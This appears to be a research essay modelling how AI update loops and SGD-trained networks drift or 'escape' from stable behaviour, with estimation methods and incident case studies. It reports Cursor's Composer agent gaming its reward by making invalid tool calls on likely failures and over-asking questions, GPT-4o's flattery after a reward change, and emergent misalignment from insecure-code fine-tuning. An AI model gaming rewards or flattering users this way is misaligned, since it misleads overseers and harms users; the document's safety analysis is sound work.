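where both λ and ψ are random. The multiplier λ averages less than 1, which keeps the belief from growing without limit, but it is sometimes above 1. A run of such multipliers compounds, so an already large deviation grows by more at each step than a small one would. The probability of a deviation larger than D then falls like a power of D,

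$$P(|x| > D) \approx K D^{-\kappa}$$

If successive multipliers are independent, κ is the positive solution of E[λ^κ] = 1. If λ is 1.1 or 0.8 with equal probability, κ is about 5.7, and a deviation twice as large is about 50 times as rare. Under a normal distribution, a deviation of eight standard deviations is about 50 billion times as rare as one of four.

A lower gain still makes large deviations rarer. Halving the gain in this example changes the multipliers to 1.05 and 0.9 and raises κ to about 10.5, so a deviation twice as large is now about 1,400 times as rare. Benhabib and Dave likewise find that the tails become thinner as the gain approaches zero. Their result has the advantage of holding at a fixed gain, but, as Williams notes, it applies only to models with a single belief that enters linearly.

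Estimating κ from data is hard because the result can depend heavily on the assumed model. Using monthly dividends on the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010, Benhabib and Dave estimate κ at 1,858 if they assume each dividend depends on the previous dividend, and at 7.5 if they assume it depends on the current and previous shocks. Large excursions are practically impossible at the first value and a realistic risk at the second.

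If the noise in an update loop grows as behaviour moves away from normal, an estimate based on ordinary fluctuations would understate how often escapes occur. This could happen if ratings become more erratic as an assistant becomes more flattering. One can check for it by comparing the spread of updates at the rest point with the spread after a small push.

Single shocks can also be extreme, for instance when a logging fault corrupts a whole batch. If the probability of a shock larger than z falls like z^(−1.5), one shock is enough to cause an escape, and halving the gain makes the wait only about 2.8 times as long. Many training systems cap the size of each update (called clipping), which removes the danger from a single batch.

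### From simulations to an estimate

S alone doesn't give a waiting time, so the practical method is to simulate the reduced loop, the model of a few behavioural measures fitted to the system's history. The first step is to define an exit, such as a refusal rate above 10%. Each run starts at the rest point, with every lagging estimate at its usual value, and continues until the first exit.

Some runs will reach the time limit without exiting. Leaving them out makes the mean exit time too short, because these runs tend to take the longest to exit. If the chance of an exit is about the same at every update, a better estimate is the total number of updates in all runs divided by the number of exits. Its standard error is about 10% with 100 exits and about 5% with 400.

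The next step is to repeat this at several gains and plot log(ε × mean exit time) against 1/ε. If the points lie close to a straight line, its slope estimates S and its intercept gives the constant that the theory does not determine. Extending the line then predicts the mean exit time at a lower gain.

The Gaussian version of the suggestion learner suits this method well. If we treat its updates as continuous, a standard formula gives mean exit times of about 38 updates at a gain of 0.1, 187 at 0.05, 5,100 at 0.02 and 726,000 at 0.01. A line through the points for 0.05 and 0.02 has a slope of 0.080, compared with the true S of 0.094. The line predicts 552,000 updates at a gain of 0.01, about a quarter too few. This error is tolerable, given that the true exit time is more than a hundred times as long as either of those used to fit the line.

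The inflation model shows how the same procedure can overshoot. Extrapolating from the means at gains of 0.01 and 0.005 in the table of exit times at the start of this section gives a mean of about 7,000 periods at 0.001. The second set of simulations in the QuantEcon lecture has slightly different means at the same two gains, 164 and 426, and extrapolating from these gives about 17,000. The simulated mean at 0.001 is 4,629. Sampling error explains much of the gap between the two predictions. Both are too high because the slope of the line falls at smaller gains, from about 0.0026 towards the true S of 0.0005.

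Extrapolation can also underestimate the wait. For the tighter intercept prior, the waits that Sargent and Williams report at gains of 0.05 and 0.03 give a slope of about 0.08, well below their computed S of 0.28. Extrapolating to a gain of 0.015 gives about 23,000 periods with the slope of 0.08 and about 18 million with 0.28. They report no simulated mean at that gain, so we can't tell from their figures which prediction is closer.

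The error range should therefore include uncertainty about the slope as well as sampling error. For the inflation model, extrapolating from a gain of 0.005 to 0.001 gives about 2,000 periods if the wait grows only like 1/ε, 7,000 to 17,000 if the measured slope continues, and 3,000 if the computed S applies. This range is wide, but it contains the simulated value. For the tighter prior, the range is 1,600 to 18 million periods, so the available simulations can't support an extrapolation that far. Neither range accounts for possible differences between the reduced loop and the real one.

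The last step is to convert updates into calendar time. If the inflation model updated every five hours, roughly the cycle Cursor reports for Composer, its mean exit time of 77 updates at a gain of 0.02 would be 385 hours, or about 16 days. This is not an estimate for Composer or any other AI product.

The conversion has to use the gain and batch size that go with the update schedule. Suppose a developer starts updating twice as often, with half the data and half the gain each time. The learner still forgets at the same rate per day. S halves because each batch is half as large, so S/ε doesn't change, and the expected wait contains twice as many updates but lasts roughly the same number of days. If the developer doesn't reduce the gain, the learner forgets twice as fast, and escapes become more frequent.

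### Simulating events that almost never happen

Direct simulation becomes impractical when escapes are rare. Observing 100 escapes of the suggestion learner at a gain of 0.01 would take about 73 million updates. That is easy for a learner with one number, but not for a simulation that includes a language model and artificial users. Two standard methods reduce the computation needed.

Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If p is the real probability of a run of data and q is its probability in the altered simulation, each run that ends in the event counts as p/q, and every other run counts as zero. The average over all runs estimates the event's real probability.

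Suppose each of 100 users independently accepts a suggestion with probability 0.4, and the event is that at most 20 of them accept. Its exact probability is about 1 in 61,000, so 10,000 direct simulations would most likely contain no example. If the simulated users accept with probability 0.2 instead, the event happens in 56% of runs. A run with k acceptances has the weight

$$\frac{p}{q} = \Big(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\Big)^{k}\Big(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\Big)^{100-k}$$

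which is about 0.0001 when k = 20. With 1,000 such runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 6%. Direct simulation would need about 16 million runs for the same precision.

The analyst uses the learner's escape route to decide how to alter the data. In the suggestion example, the acceptance probability should fall from 40% to about 13% as the estimate approaches the threshold. The method can fail unnoticed if the analyst has missed a route. If two routes are equally likely and the simulation pushes the learner along only one, most sets of runs will include no escapes along the other. The estimate will then be about half the true probability, though its calculated standard error may still be small.

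Multilevel splitting does not alter the data. It concentrates computation on runs that have already moved toward the edge of the region. The analyst sets a series of levels between the rest point and the edge. Whenever a run reaches a new level, the program saves its state and starts several copies from it, each with fresh random data. The probability of an escape is the product of the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before.

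Suppose there are five stages, and in each one a tenth of the runs reach the next level before falling back to the rest point. The chance that an excursion becomes an escape is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, 5,000 in all, the standard error would be about 21% of the estimate if the runs were independent. Direct simulation would need about 2.2 million excursions to be as precise. If a new excursion begins every 50 updates on average, the mean wait for an escape is about 5 million updates. Copies of the same run share a history, so the real error is larger than 21%, and repeating the whole procedure several times measures it better.

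Splitting needs no formula for the noise, so it is the easier method for a complicated simulator. But each copy must contain the learner's full state, including lagging estimates such as R in the inflation model. If the levels are based only on the refusal rate, the program will stop runs in which some unmeasured trait has begun to change but refusals haven't, and those may be the runs most likely to escape later.

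Both methods require a simulator, because running them on a live product would mean changing how users behave or restarting users from a saved moment.

### What zero escapes can show

A developer without a simulator may have only a record of N updates and no escapes. If every update has the same chance p of an escape, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−pN). This drops to 5% when pN is about 3. With 95% confidence, then,

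$$p < \frac{3}{N}$$

and the mean wait is more than N/3 updates. After 200 quiet updates, the chance of an escape could still be as high as 1.5% per update, with a mean wait of only 67. To show that the mean wait exceeds 1,000 updates, the developer would need 3,000 without an escape, which takes about 20 months at five hours each.

A constant chance of escape per update is a reasonable approximation for some simple learners. Kolyuzhnov and colleagues found that escape times in the inflation model roughly follow the exponential distribution this implies, even at gains where large-deviation theory predicts the wrong mean. The approximation fails just after a learner starts from its rest point, because an escape takes time to develop. In the QuantEcon lecture, the fastest of 50 simulated governments with a gain of 0.005 took 124 periods to escape, so seeing no escapes in the first 100 periods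 would have been no evidence that later periods were safe.

The bound also assumes that the loop stays the same, so updates from before a change of base model, reward or gain don't count towards N for the new loop. Records from several products can be added together only if the products have the same escape rate and their shocks are independent. The shocks aren't independent if, for example, the products all learn from the same news event.

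Finally, the developer must be able to recognise an escape. If nobody measured medical advice, finding no escapes in refusals puts no limit on how often escapes occur in that advice. Any limit also applies only to escapes of the size counted. For Williams's monopolist with independent shocks, a million periods without a large escape at one gain would put the chance of a large escape below 3 in a million per period, but smaller departures could still be common, and the bound would not carry over to a higher gain.

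## Testing whether neural networks escape in the same way

A language model adjusts billions of numbers instead of the handful that the learners in the previous sections adjust, but it learns in a closely related way. Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD repeatedly draws a random batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. With a fixed learning rate, SGD is a constant-gain learner, so researchers have applied the theory of rare exits to it and measured exit times in small networks.

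Those networks take much longer to leave a rest point when the noise is weaker, roughly as the theory predicts. The evidence for language models is more limited, and nearly all of it comes from training on fixed data.

### Learning rate, batch size and barriers

With weights x, learning rate η and batches of m examples, each SGD step is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla L_m(x_k)$$

where ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on the batch. Averaged over batches, it equals the gradient of the loss L on the whole training set. The average update therefore points downhill on L, and the stable rest points are the bottoms of its valleys, called minima. The learning rate plays the part of the gain.

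If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², each step with learning rate η and batch size m adds noise of variance η²σ²/m. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the noise per unit of time has variance ησ²/m. For a given σ², this variance depends only on η/m, so halving the learning rate reduces it as much as doubling the batch size.

To leave a valley, the weights have to climb at least to its lowest pass, a height ΔL above the bottom. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, the escape formula from the earlier section gives a typical wait of about exp(2mΔL/(ησ²)).

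Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and this can matter as much as the height of the barrier. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a perfectly round valley in two dimensions. With a noise variance of 1 in each direction, the quasi-potential, which measures how hard it is to escape, is 2. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, the total noise is the same but the quasi-potential falls to 1.33, because the learner can leave along the noisier direction. At η/m = 0.1, this makes escape nearly 800 times faster.

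Their theorem covers a continuous approximation of SGD, in which random noise disturbs a smooth path at every instant. Hu, Li and colleagues (2017) warn in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* that they proved the approximation accurate only over a fixed stretch of time, whereas an escape can take exponentially longer. The bounds by Azizian and colleagues apply to SGD itself, so the exponential law no longer depends on the approximation, though it still depends on the kind of noise.

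### Noise that grows with the loss

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, argue that the noise changes as the network climbs. With a squared-error loss, each example's gradient is proportional to the network's error on that example. A network that fits its data well therefore receives little noise, and one that has begun to climb out of its valley receives more, which helps it climb further. They derive a typical wait proportional to

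$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{pass}}}{L_{\text{min}}}\right)^{\frac{m}{\eta h}+1-\frac{n}{2}}$$

Here L_pass and L_min are the losses at the pass and at the minimum, h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, and n is the number of directions with large curvature.

This is a power law in the ratio of the losses, but the learning rate is in the exponent, so the wait still grows exponentially as η shrinks. It differs from the constant-noise formula mainly in which valleys it predicts will hold a network longest. A pass 0.03 above the bottom is a serious obstacle if the loss at the bottom is 0.01, because the loss has to quadruple, but a minor one if the loss there is 1, because it has to rise by only 3%. With a perfect fit, the noise vanishes and the network never leaves, whereas the constant-noise formula would still predict an exit.

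The escape rate also depends on n, the number of sharply curved directions at the minimum. With a batch size of 10, a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 95.6 (the value Mori and colleagues measured in a small network), the formula predicts that the network can't stay near a minimum at all if n is greater than 22.

An update loop is unlikely to reach the noiseless case. Users disagree with each other, so even a model that fits their average reaction will receive conflicting gradients from new data.

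### Exits through a single large jump

Both laws assume that a network leaves a valley through many small pushes. If the gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, a single shock can be enough, as in the earlier example of a corrupted batch. *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2019) builds on a result that the wait in this case depends on the valley's width, not its depth. If the probability of a shock larger than z falls like z^(−α), doubling the distance to the edge multiplies the wait by 2^α, or about 2.8 for α = 1.5.

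Wang and Rhee (2024), in *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, add a cap on how far the learner can move in one step. If the edge is a distance r away and the cap is b, in the simplest case an exit needs J jumps, where J is r/b rounded up. The number of steps before an exit then grows roughly like

$$\eta^{-[1+J(\alpha-1)]}$$

*First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same count of jumps to SGD near a minimum.

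The table compares the laws when a developer halves the learning rate and keeps the batch size the same. It assumes α = 1.5 for the jumps. For the gradual climbs, it assumes the exponential factor in the wait is e⁵, or about 148, before the learning rate is halved.

| How the learner leaves | Increase in the number of steps |
|---|---|
| Steady drift, no barrier | 2 times |
| One large jump | 2.8 times |
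| Two capped jumps | 4 times |
| Three capped jumps | 5.7 times |
| Gradual climb, constant noise | about 300 times |
| Gradual climb, noise proportional to the loss | about 300 times |

If large jumps dominate, lowering the learning rate adds little safety, and the way the learner will escape is harder to predict. Gradual escapes nearly all follow the same route. Wang and Rhee show that with heavy tails, the learner follows its average path until a jump interrupts it, and the size and place of the jumps vary from one escape to the next. Watching for early movement along a known route would then give little or no warning.

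Their cap limits the whole step to a fixed length. Training software commonly caps the gradient first and then multiplies it by the learning rate η, so the longest possible step shrinks along with η. An exit then needs more jumps at a lower learning rate. Because the cap bounds the shocks, the theory for bounded shocks implies that the exponential law should return once η is small enough, but none of these papers tests this.

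Researchers disagree about how common heavy-tailed noise is. Nguyen and colleagues rely on earlier measurements that found α well below 2 in several networks. Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, cite other measurements that found Gaussian noise, and argue that averaging over a large batch should make the noise Gaussian. That argument fails if α is below 2, because single gradients then have infinite variance. Anyone modelling a particular loop would have to measure its noise.

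### Exit times in small networks

Ibayashi and Imaizumi trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on data about the scribes of medieval manuscripts. They let it settle at a minimum, then counted how many SGD steps it took to leave the surrounding region, repeating this 100 times per setting. The number of steps grew about exponentially with the inverse of the learning rate (1/η), the batch size and the height of the barrier. Their formula for the effect of curvature is doubtful, because it divides by the square root of the noise covariance, while the standard formula divides by the covariance itself. This problem doesn't affect the dependence on learning rate and batch size.

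Mori and colleagues used a network with ten hidden units that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. After 100,000 training steps, its loss had levelled off at about 0.035. They then continued training with batches of 10 at several learning rates and measured how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds. These times followed a power law in the threshold, with roughly the predicted exponents. This was a weaker test of the formula's dependence on n, since they could only estimate n as about 10 and chose 9 because it fitted.

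Nguyen and colleagues also timed exits in digit-recognition networks, but they wanted to find how small the learning rate must be for SGD to match its continuous approximation. Larger networks needed smaller learning rates. The experiment doesn't establish that large jumps caused the exits.

In all three experiments, a network counts as having escaped once it passes a chosen distance or loss. None of them shows a network settling into different behaviour afterwards.

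### Delayed learning as an escape

An experiment from June 2026 does show that. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner try to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, then much later suddenly starts to do well on new ones. They propose that the network is stuck in a valley where it has learned only some of the useful features, until noise carries it over a barrier.

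Their network has three layers, 170 weights and no nonlinear units, so they can work out its valleys mathematically. It must learn two features of the data, but a penalty on large weights can make the weaker feature not worth learning. To trap the network without the weaker feature, they trained it under a penalty just strong enough to remove that feature, then reduced the penalty and continued training with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64.

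Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). The trapped network stayed trapped for about 5,500 epochs (44,000 steps) and then changed abruptly. A network that started with neither feature took more than 7,000 epochs to learn one and more than 10,000 to learn both. In a separate run with only 25 training examples, the error on new data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, as in grokking.

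To test the exponential law, Ersoy and Wiesner measured the wait at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 random seeds at each. The law predicts that the logarithm of the wait rises linearly with 1/η. A straight line fits their data with an R² of 0.991, where 1 would be perfect. If the wait grew like a power of 1/η, as with large jumps, a straight line through the same five learning rates would have an R² of about 0.91. The result favours a gradual climb, though five points can't rule out every alternative. They kept the batch size fixed, so the experiment did not test whether doubling it has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

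The paper's account of the barrier is harder to accept. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, about fifty times the 0.003 that the authors calculate from the loss. They attribute the gap to the many directions in which the weights can move, but in their formula that correction shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The cause might be their estimate of the noise, which adds up the noise in all the weights, although only the noise along the escape route helps the network escape.

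The waiting times are also puzzling. Even with no barrier, lowering the learning rate from 0.08 to 0.0005 would lengthen the wait from 5,500 epochs to 880,000, and a barrier would lengthen it much more. The reported settings may contain an error, because the text gives the reduced penalty as 0.32 and a figure caption gives it as 0.03. By the paper's equations, learning the weaker feature lowers the total loss only when the penalty is below about 0.295, so at 0.32 the supposed trap would be the better solution. I would treat the straight line as evidence that noise drives these exits, but I would not rely on it for the size of the barrier.

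### Sudden changes that need no luck

The average update alone can also produce a long plateau followed by a sudden change. Suppose a displacement starts at 0.001 and grows by 1% per step. It takes about 694 steps to reach 1 and stays below 0.1 for about the first 463, so a plot would show a nearly flat line and then a rapid rise. A network leaves a saddle in this way. A saddle is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero but the loss curves downward in some direction. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives how the length of the plateau depends on the size of the initial weights. The paper fits one constant at a single starting size, and its predictions for other sizes closely match simulations without sampling noise.

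Large networks may also lack the barriers that the escape laws assume. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that SGD can't get trapped behind a barrier if every point has a path to lower loss that never climbs. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews evidence that separately trained solutions are often connected by curved paths along which the loss stays close to zero. Two models on such a path fit the training data equally well but might treat unusual requests differently. If so, no barrier in the loss would stop further training from moving a model away from the behaviour that developers prefer.

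The theory also assumes smaller steps than the learning rates used in practice produce. With a learning rate of η, SGD overshoots in any direction where the curvature exceeds 1/η and becomes unstable where it exceeds 2/η. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and found several curvatures 5% to 14% above 2/η. Training didn't diverge, because the curvature along the steps it took stayed at about 2/η. In such directions, a network can leave a valley without any unlucky data, and a formula that assumes small steps won't predict when.

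A control run with batches so large that almost no sampling noise remains would separate these cases. If the sudden change still happens at about the same time, chance didn't cause it.

### Sudden changes in language models

The best-known abrupt change in a fine-tuned language model is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

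The average push of the data probably caused this change. Every example rewarded the same hidden harm, so the original behaviour was no longer a rest point and the model could leave it without an unlucky batch. The finding still matters for escapes because it suggests that a chance run of bad data about one subject could change a model's behaviour on many others.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but the result depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training text. After the researchers evened these out while preserving the meaning, training could again push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They looked for an abrupt change in the models' internal representations that would reliably predict when misalignment begins, but found none. The representations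 drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse. These results don't support the idea of a model waiting behind a barrier, but they don't rule it out, because the experiments did not measure waiting times.

Chance does drive one kind of escape in language models, but it happens during text generation and leaves the weights unchanged. A model can get stuck repeating a phrase because each repetition becomes part of the text it continues from and makes the next one more likely. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models, Farid found that the chance of leaving such a loop at each word is roughly exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature and the barrier Δ is the gap between the model's score for the repeated word and its score for the best alternative.

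A model escapes the loop about once in N words, on average, when N·exp(−Δ/T) = 1, so T = Δ/ln N. With a gap Δ of 5, escaping within 100 words requires a temperature T of about 1.1, and escaping within 10,000 words requires about 0.54. The gap widens as the loop continues, then levels off.

This is the closest measured parallel to an update loop, because the model's own output creates the barrier. Farid tried three ways of breaking the loops: raising the temperature when a loop starts, rolling the text back to where the loop began, and adjusting the temperature by feedback. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the methods acting on the noise, while the trap is stored in the text. By analogy, changing the noise in an update loop may do little about a habit that the retained training data keep reinforcing.

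### What a closed-loop test would need

Apart from the repetition loops, these experiments hold the source of the data fixed, so a barrier has a definite height. An update loop generally has no fixed loss, so a barrier measured on today's data could grow, or it could shrink as soon as the model starts to climb it, as happened to the government in the inflation model.

In some experiments, a model's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Veprikov and colleagues retrained regression models on their own predictions, and Shi and colleagues trained small networks by reinforcement learning, where the learner's choices determine its data. Neither study measured how the time to escape from a stable rest point changes with the gain. No published experiment appears to have measured this for a language model over many rounds of deployment and retraining.

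Such an experiment could use a small language model and simulated users whose reactions depend on its answers. The researchers would confirm that the starting behaviour is stable, then measure the wait before escape at four or more learning rates, with perhaps 50 runs at each. They would also need to vary the batch size, because changing only the learning rate can't show that η/m is the right measure of noise.

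Two comparisons would help identify the cause of any sudden change. The first is to train with much larger batches, which would remove most of the chance variation. A change that still happened at about the same time would be steady drift. The second is to train on fresh data from users of the original checkpoint, so that the current model's behavior doesn't influence its training data. If departures then became much rarer, that influence must have been making them more likely.

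The number of updates needed rises quickly as the learning rate falls. If the highest rate has a mean wait of 1,000 updates and an exponential factor of e², halving the rate raises the mean wait to about 15,000 updates, and 50 runs would take about 750,000. That may be feasible with a small model and simulated users. On a live product that updates every five hours, a single run of average length would take more than eight years.

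## Telling an escape from steady drift in recorded incidents

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the evidence about deployed language models comes mostly from incidents that companies investigated. In the best-documented cases that involve retraining, the company traced the problem to rewards or data rules that favoured the unwanted behaviour, which makes steady drift the more likely explanation. But no company has published the reruns that could rule out an escape.

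### Five tests and their limits

The easiest check is whether anyone changed the reward or the rules for selecting data shortly before the shift. If someone did, steady drift is the most likely explanation, because the change may have moved or removed the rest point. Drift is still possible without such a change, since a loop can run for a long time before it exploits a flaw that its reward has always had.

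The reruns described earlier, from an older checkpoint with fresh data, are more informative. Nearly every rerun should reproduce steady drift, but few should reproduce an escape if the checkpoint predates it. If none of 20 reruns shifts, the chance of a shift over that stretch of updates is below 14%, with 95% confidence. The updates can also be repeated on the stored data with new seeds. If the shift returns with the stored data but not with fresh data, an unlikely sample of data caused it.

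Fresh data are essential because an unlucky run looks like a real change in users. For the learner that tracks code suggestions, at a gain of 0.02, the data along the most likely escape route are about 170 times as probable under a real fall in the acceptance rate as under a constant rate of 40%. An analyst with only the logs would probably conclude that users had changed. This misleading evidence is stronger for rarer escapes.

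Halving the gain can also help, but the result is good evidence of an escape only if the wait before the drift grows far more than twofold. A doubled wait fits either explanation, because halving the gain doubles the wait for steady drift and also for escapes in the inflation model at ordinary gains.

If the shift happens repeatedly, developers can compare the routes the model took. Gradual escapes and steady drift both tend to repeat their routes, so a repeated route doesn't distinguish between them. It is evidence against one-off accidents such as corrupted batches, which can push a model in a different direction each time.

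Finally, behaviour may return to normal on its own, as the government's does in the inflation model. That suggests an escape or a temporary outside disturbance, although Sargent and Williams showed that steady drift can also produce cycles. Behaviour that stays changed is not evidence against an escape, because the suggestion learner never recovers from one. Companies usually intervene before anyone can see whether the behaviour would have recovered.

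### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognized the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

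OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

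Changes that are harmless separately can reverse the direction of the average update when combined. Suppose training pushes against flattery with a strength of 3, and each of three changes weakens that push by 1.2. One change leaves a push of 1.8 against flattery, and two leave 0.6. All three together produce a push of 0.6 towards flattery, even without bad luck.

The recorded cause is evidence against an escape. OpenAI had changed the training objective, the flattery appeared in the model trained on it, and the new reward explains why the model shifted toward flattery. The shift also happened before the model's full release, so the flattery did not build up over many rounds of deployment and retraining.

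Chance could still have contributed during training. The new rewards might have left candour stable but made it easier to escape from. Repeating the training with other random seeds would test this, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison. If half the repeats had produced a balanced model, chance would have been part of the cause. The rollback is not evidence for or against this, because restoring the old weights restores the old behaviour whatever caused the change.

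The release checks also failed to catch the drift. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model trained to please raters would probably do well on both, so the trial was a weak check on this kind of drift.

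### Composer's two shortcuts

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned in the live training loop to avoid bad rewards in ways its developers did not intend.

In one incident, the problem was a rule for discarding training data. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those tasks never produced a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A proper attempt that succeeds with probability p then has an average reward of 2p − 1, while an invalid call contributes 0 because it is discarded. When p is below 0.5, the average update therefore favours the invalid call. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls as negative examples.

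The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so it could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is sometimes the right choice, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, however rarely Composer edited. The loop therefore had no rest point at a healthy rate of editing. The rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

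Both episodes fit steady drift towards behaviour that a flawed reward favoured. They also show why developers shouldn't rely only on checking for a recent change. Cursor doesn't report changing its rules before either episode, and the flaws may have been there from the start.

A constant flaw can produce a sudden change, because a model learns slowly from a behaviour it seldom tries. In the simplest policy gradient, a model might start by using a shortcut in 0.01% of opportunities and eventually reach 50%. About 99% of that training time would pass before it reached 1%.

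Jackson and colleagues say that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show progress, so chance might have affected when Composer first used a shortcut often enough to learn from it. If so, reruns would reach the same behaviour after different numbers of updates.

### Goblins, the closest other candidate

These incidents appear to fit an escape at least as well as any others published in 2025 or 2026. The closest of the others is a verbal habit that spread partly through a model's own output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and that references to goblins and similar creatures became more common in later models.

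The habit was strongest among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour the answers with creature words. The habit also spread to answers outside that setting. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit.

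The steady rise in one direction and the faulty reward both point to drift. OpenAI's comparison of answers also roughly indicates the average update, because a policy gradient reinforces a trait when outputs with it receive more reward on average than outputs without it. If a trait spreads even though outputs with it receive no more reward on average, the cause may be chance, or training on some other trait that affects this one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could make such checks more systematic.

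OpenAI removed the faulty reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so we can't tell whether recycled outputs alone would have kept the goblin habit going. If they would have, the habit had become a stable rest point of its own. GPT-5.5 used creature words even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy setting. That doesn't settle the question, because GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

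Published incidents are also a biased sample. A company has less reason to publish an incident it can't explain, and an escape might have no faulty reward or software bug behind it for engineers to find.

### Why outsiders cannot tell

Researchers outside a company can often see that a model's behaviour has changed, but they can rarely see why. For example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version had mostly stopped showing its working, even though the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Because the comparison used only two snapshots, it can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

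More frequent measurements don't solve the problem. In *ChatLog* (2023), ChatGPT's score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell back to 25.1% in September. Either a temporary escape or two ordinary updates could produce that pattern. The study could only suggest that OpenAI had released a new version around June.

A more recent comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found that behaviour reversed under one model name, ChatGPT-5. It used a simulated user open to conspiracies and delusions, and compared October 2025 tests through OpenAI's API with another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin when GPT-5 graded the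 replies, and by about 2.6 to one when people did. Results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, which makes different testing methods a less likely explanation.

The reversal is large, though the sample is small, but it isn't evidence of an escape because a planned replacement would be enough to explain it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found a similar practice at DeepSeek, where one unchanged name covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. None of the nine AI providers in the study gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the provider's published safety evaluation.

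Behaviour can also change without any training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding product in March and April 2026 to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reversed or fixed them on three dates in April. To an outsider, the decline and recovery could have looked like an excursion that ended by itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes earlier faults in the systems that run Claude, which intermittently lowered its quality.

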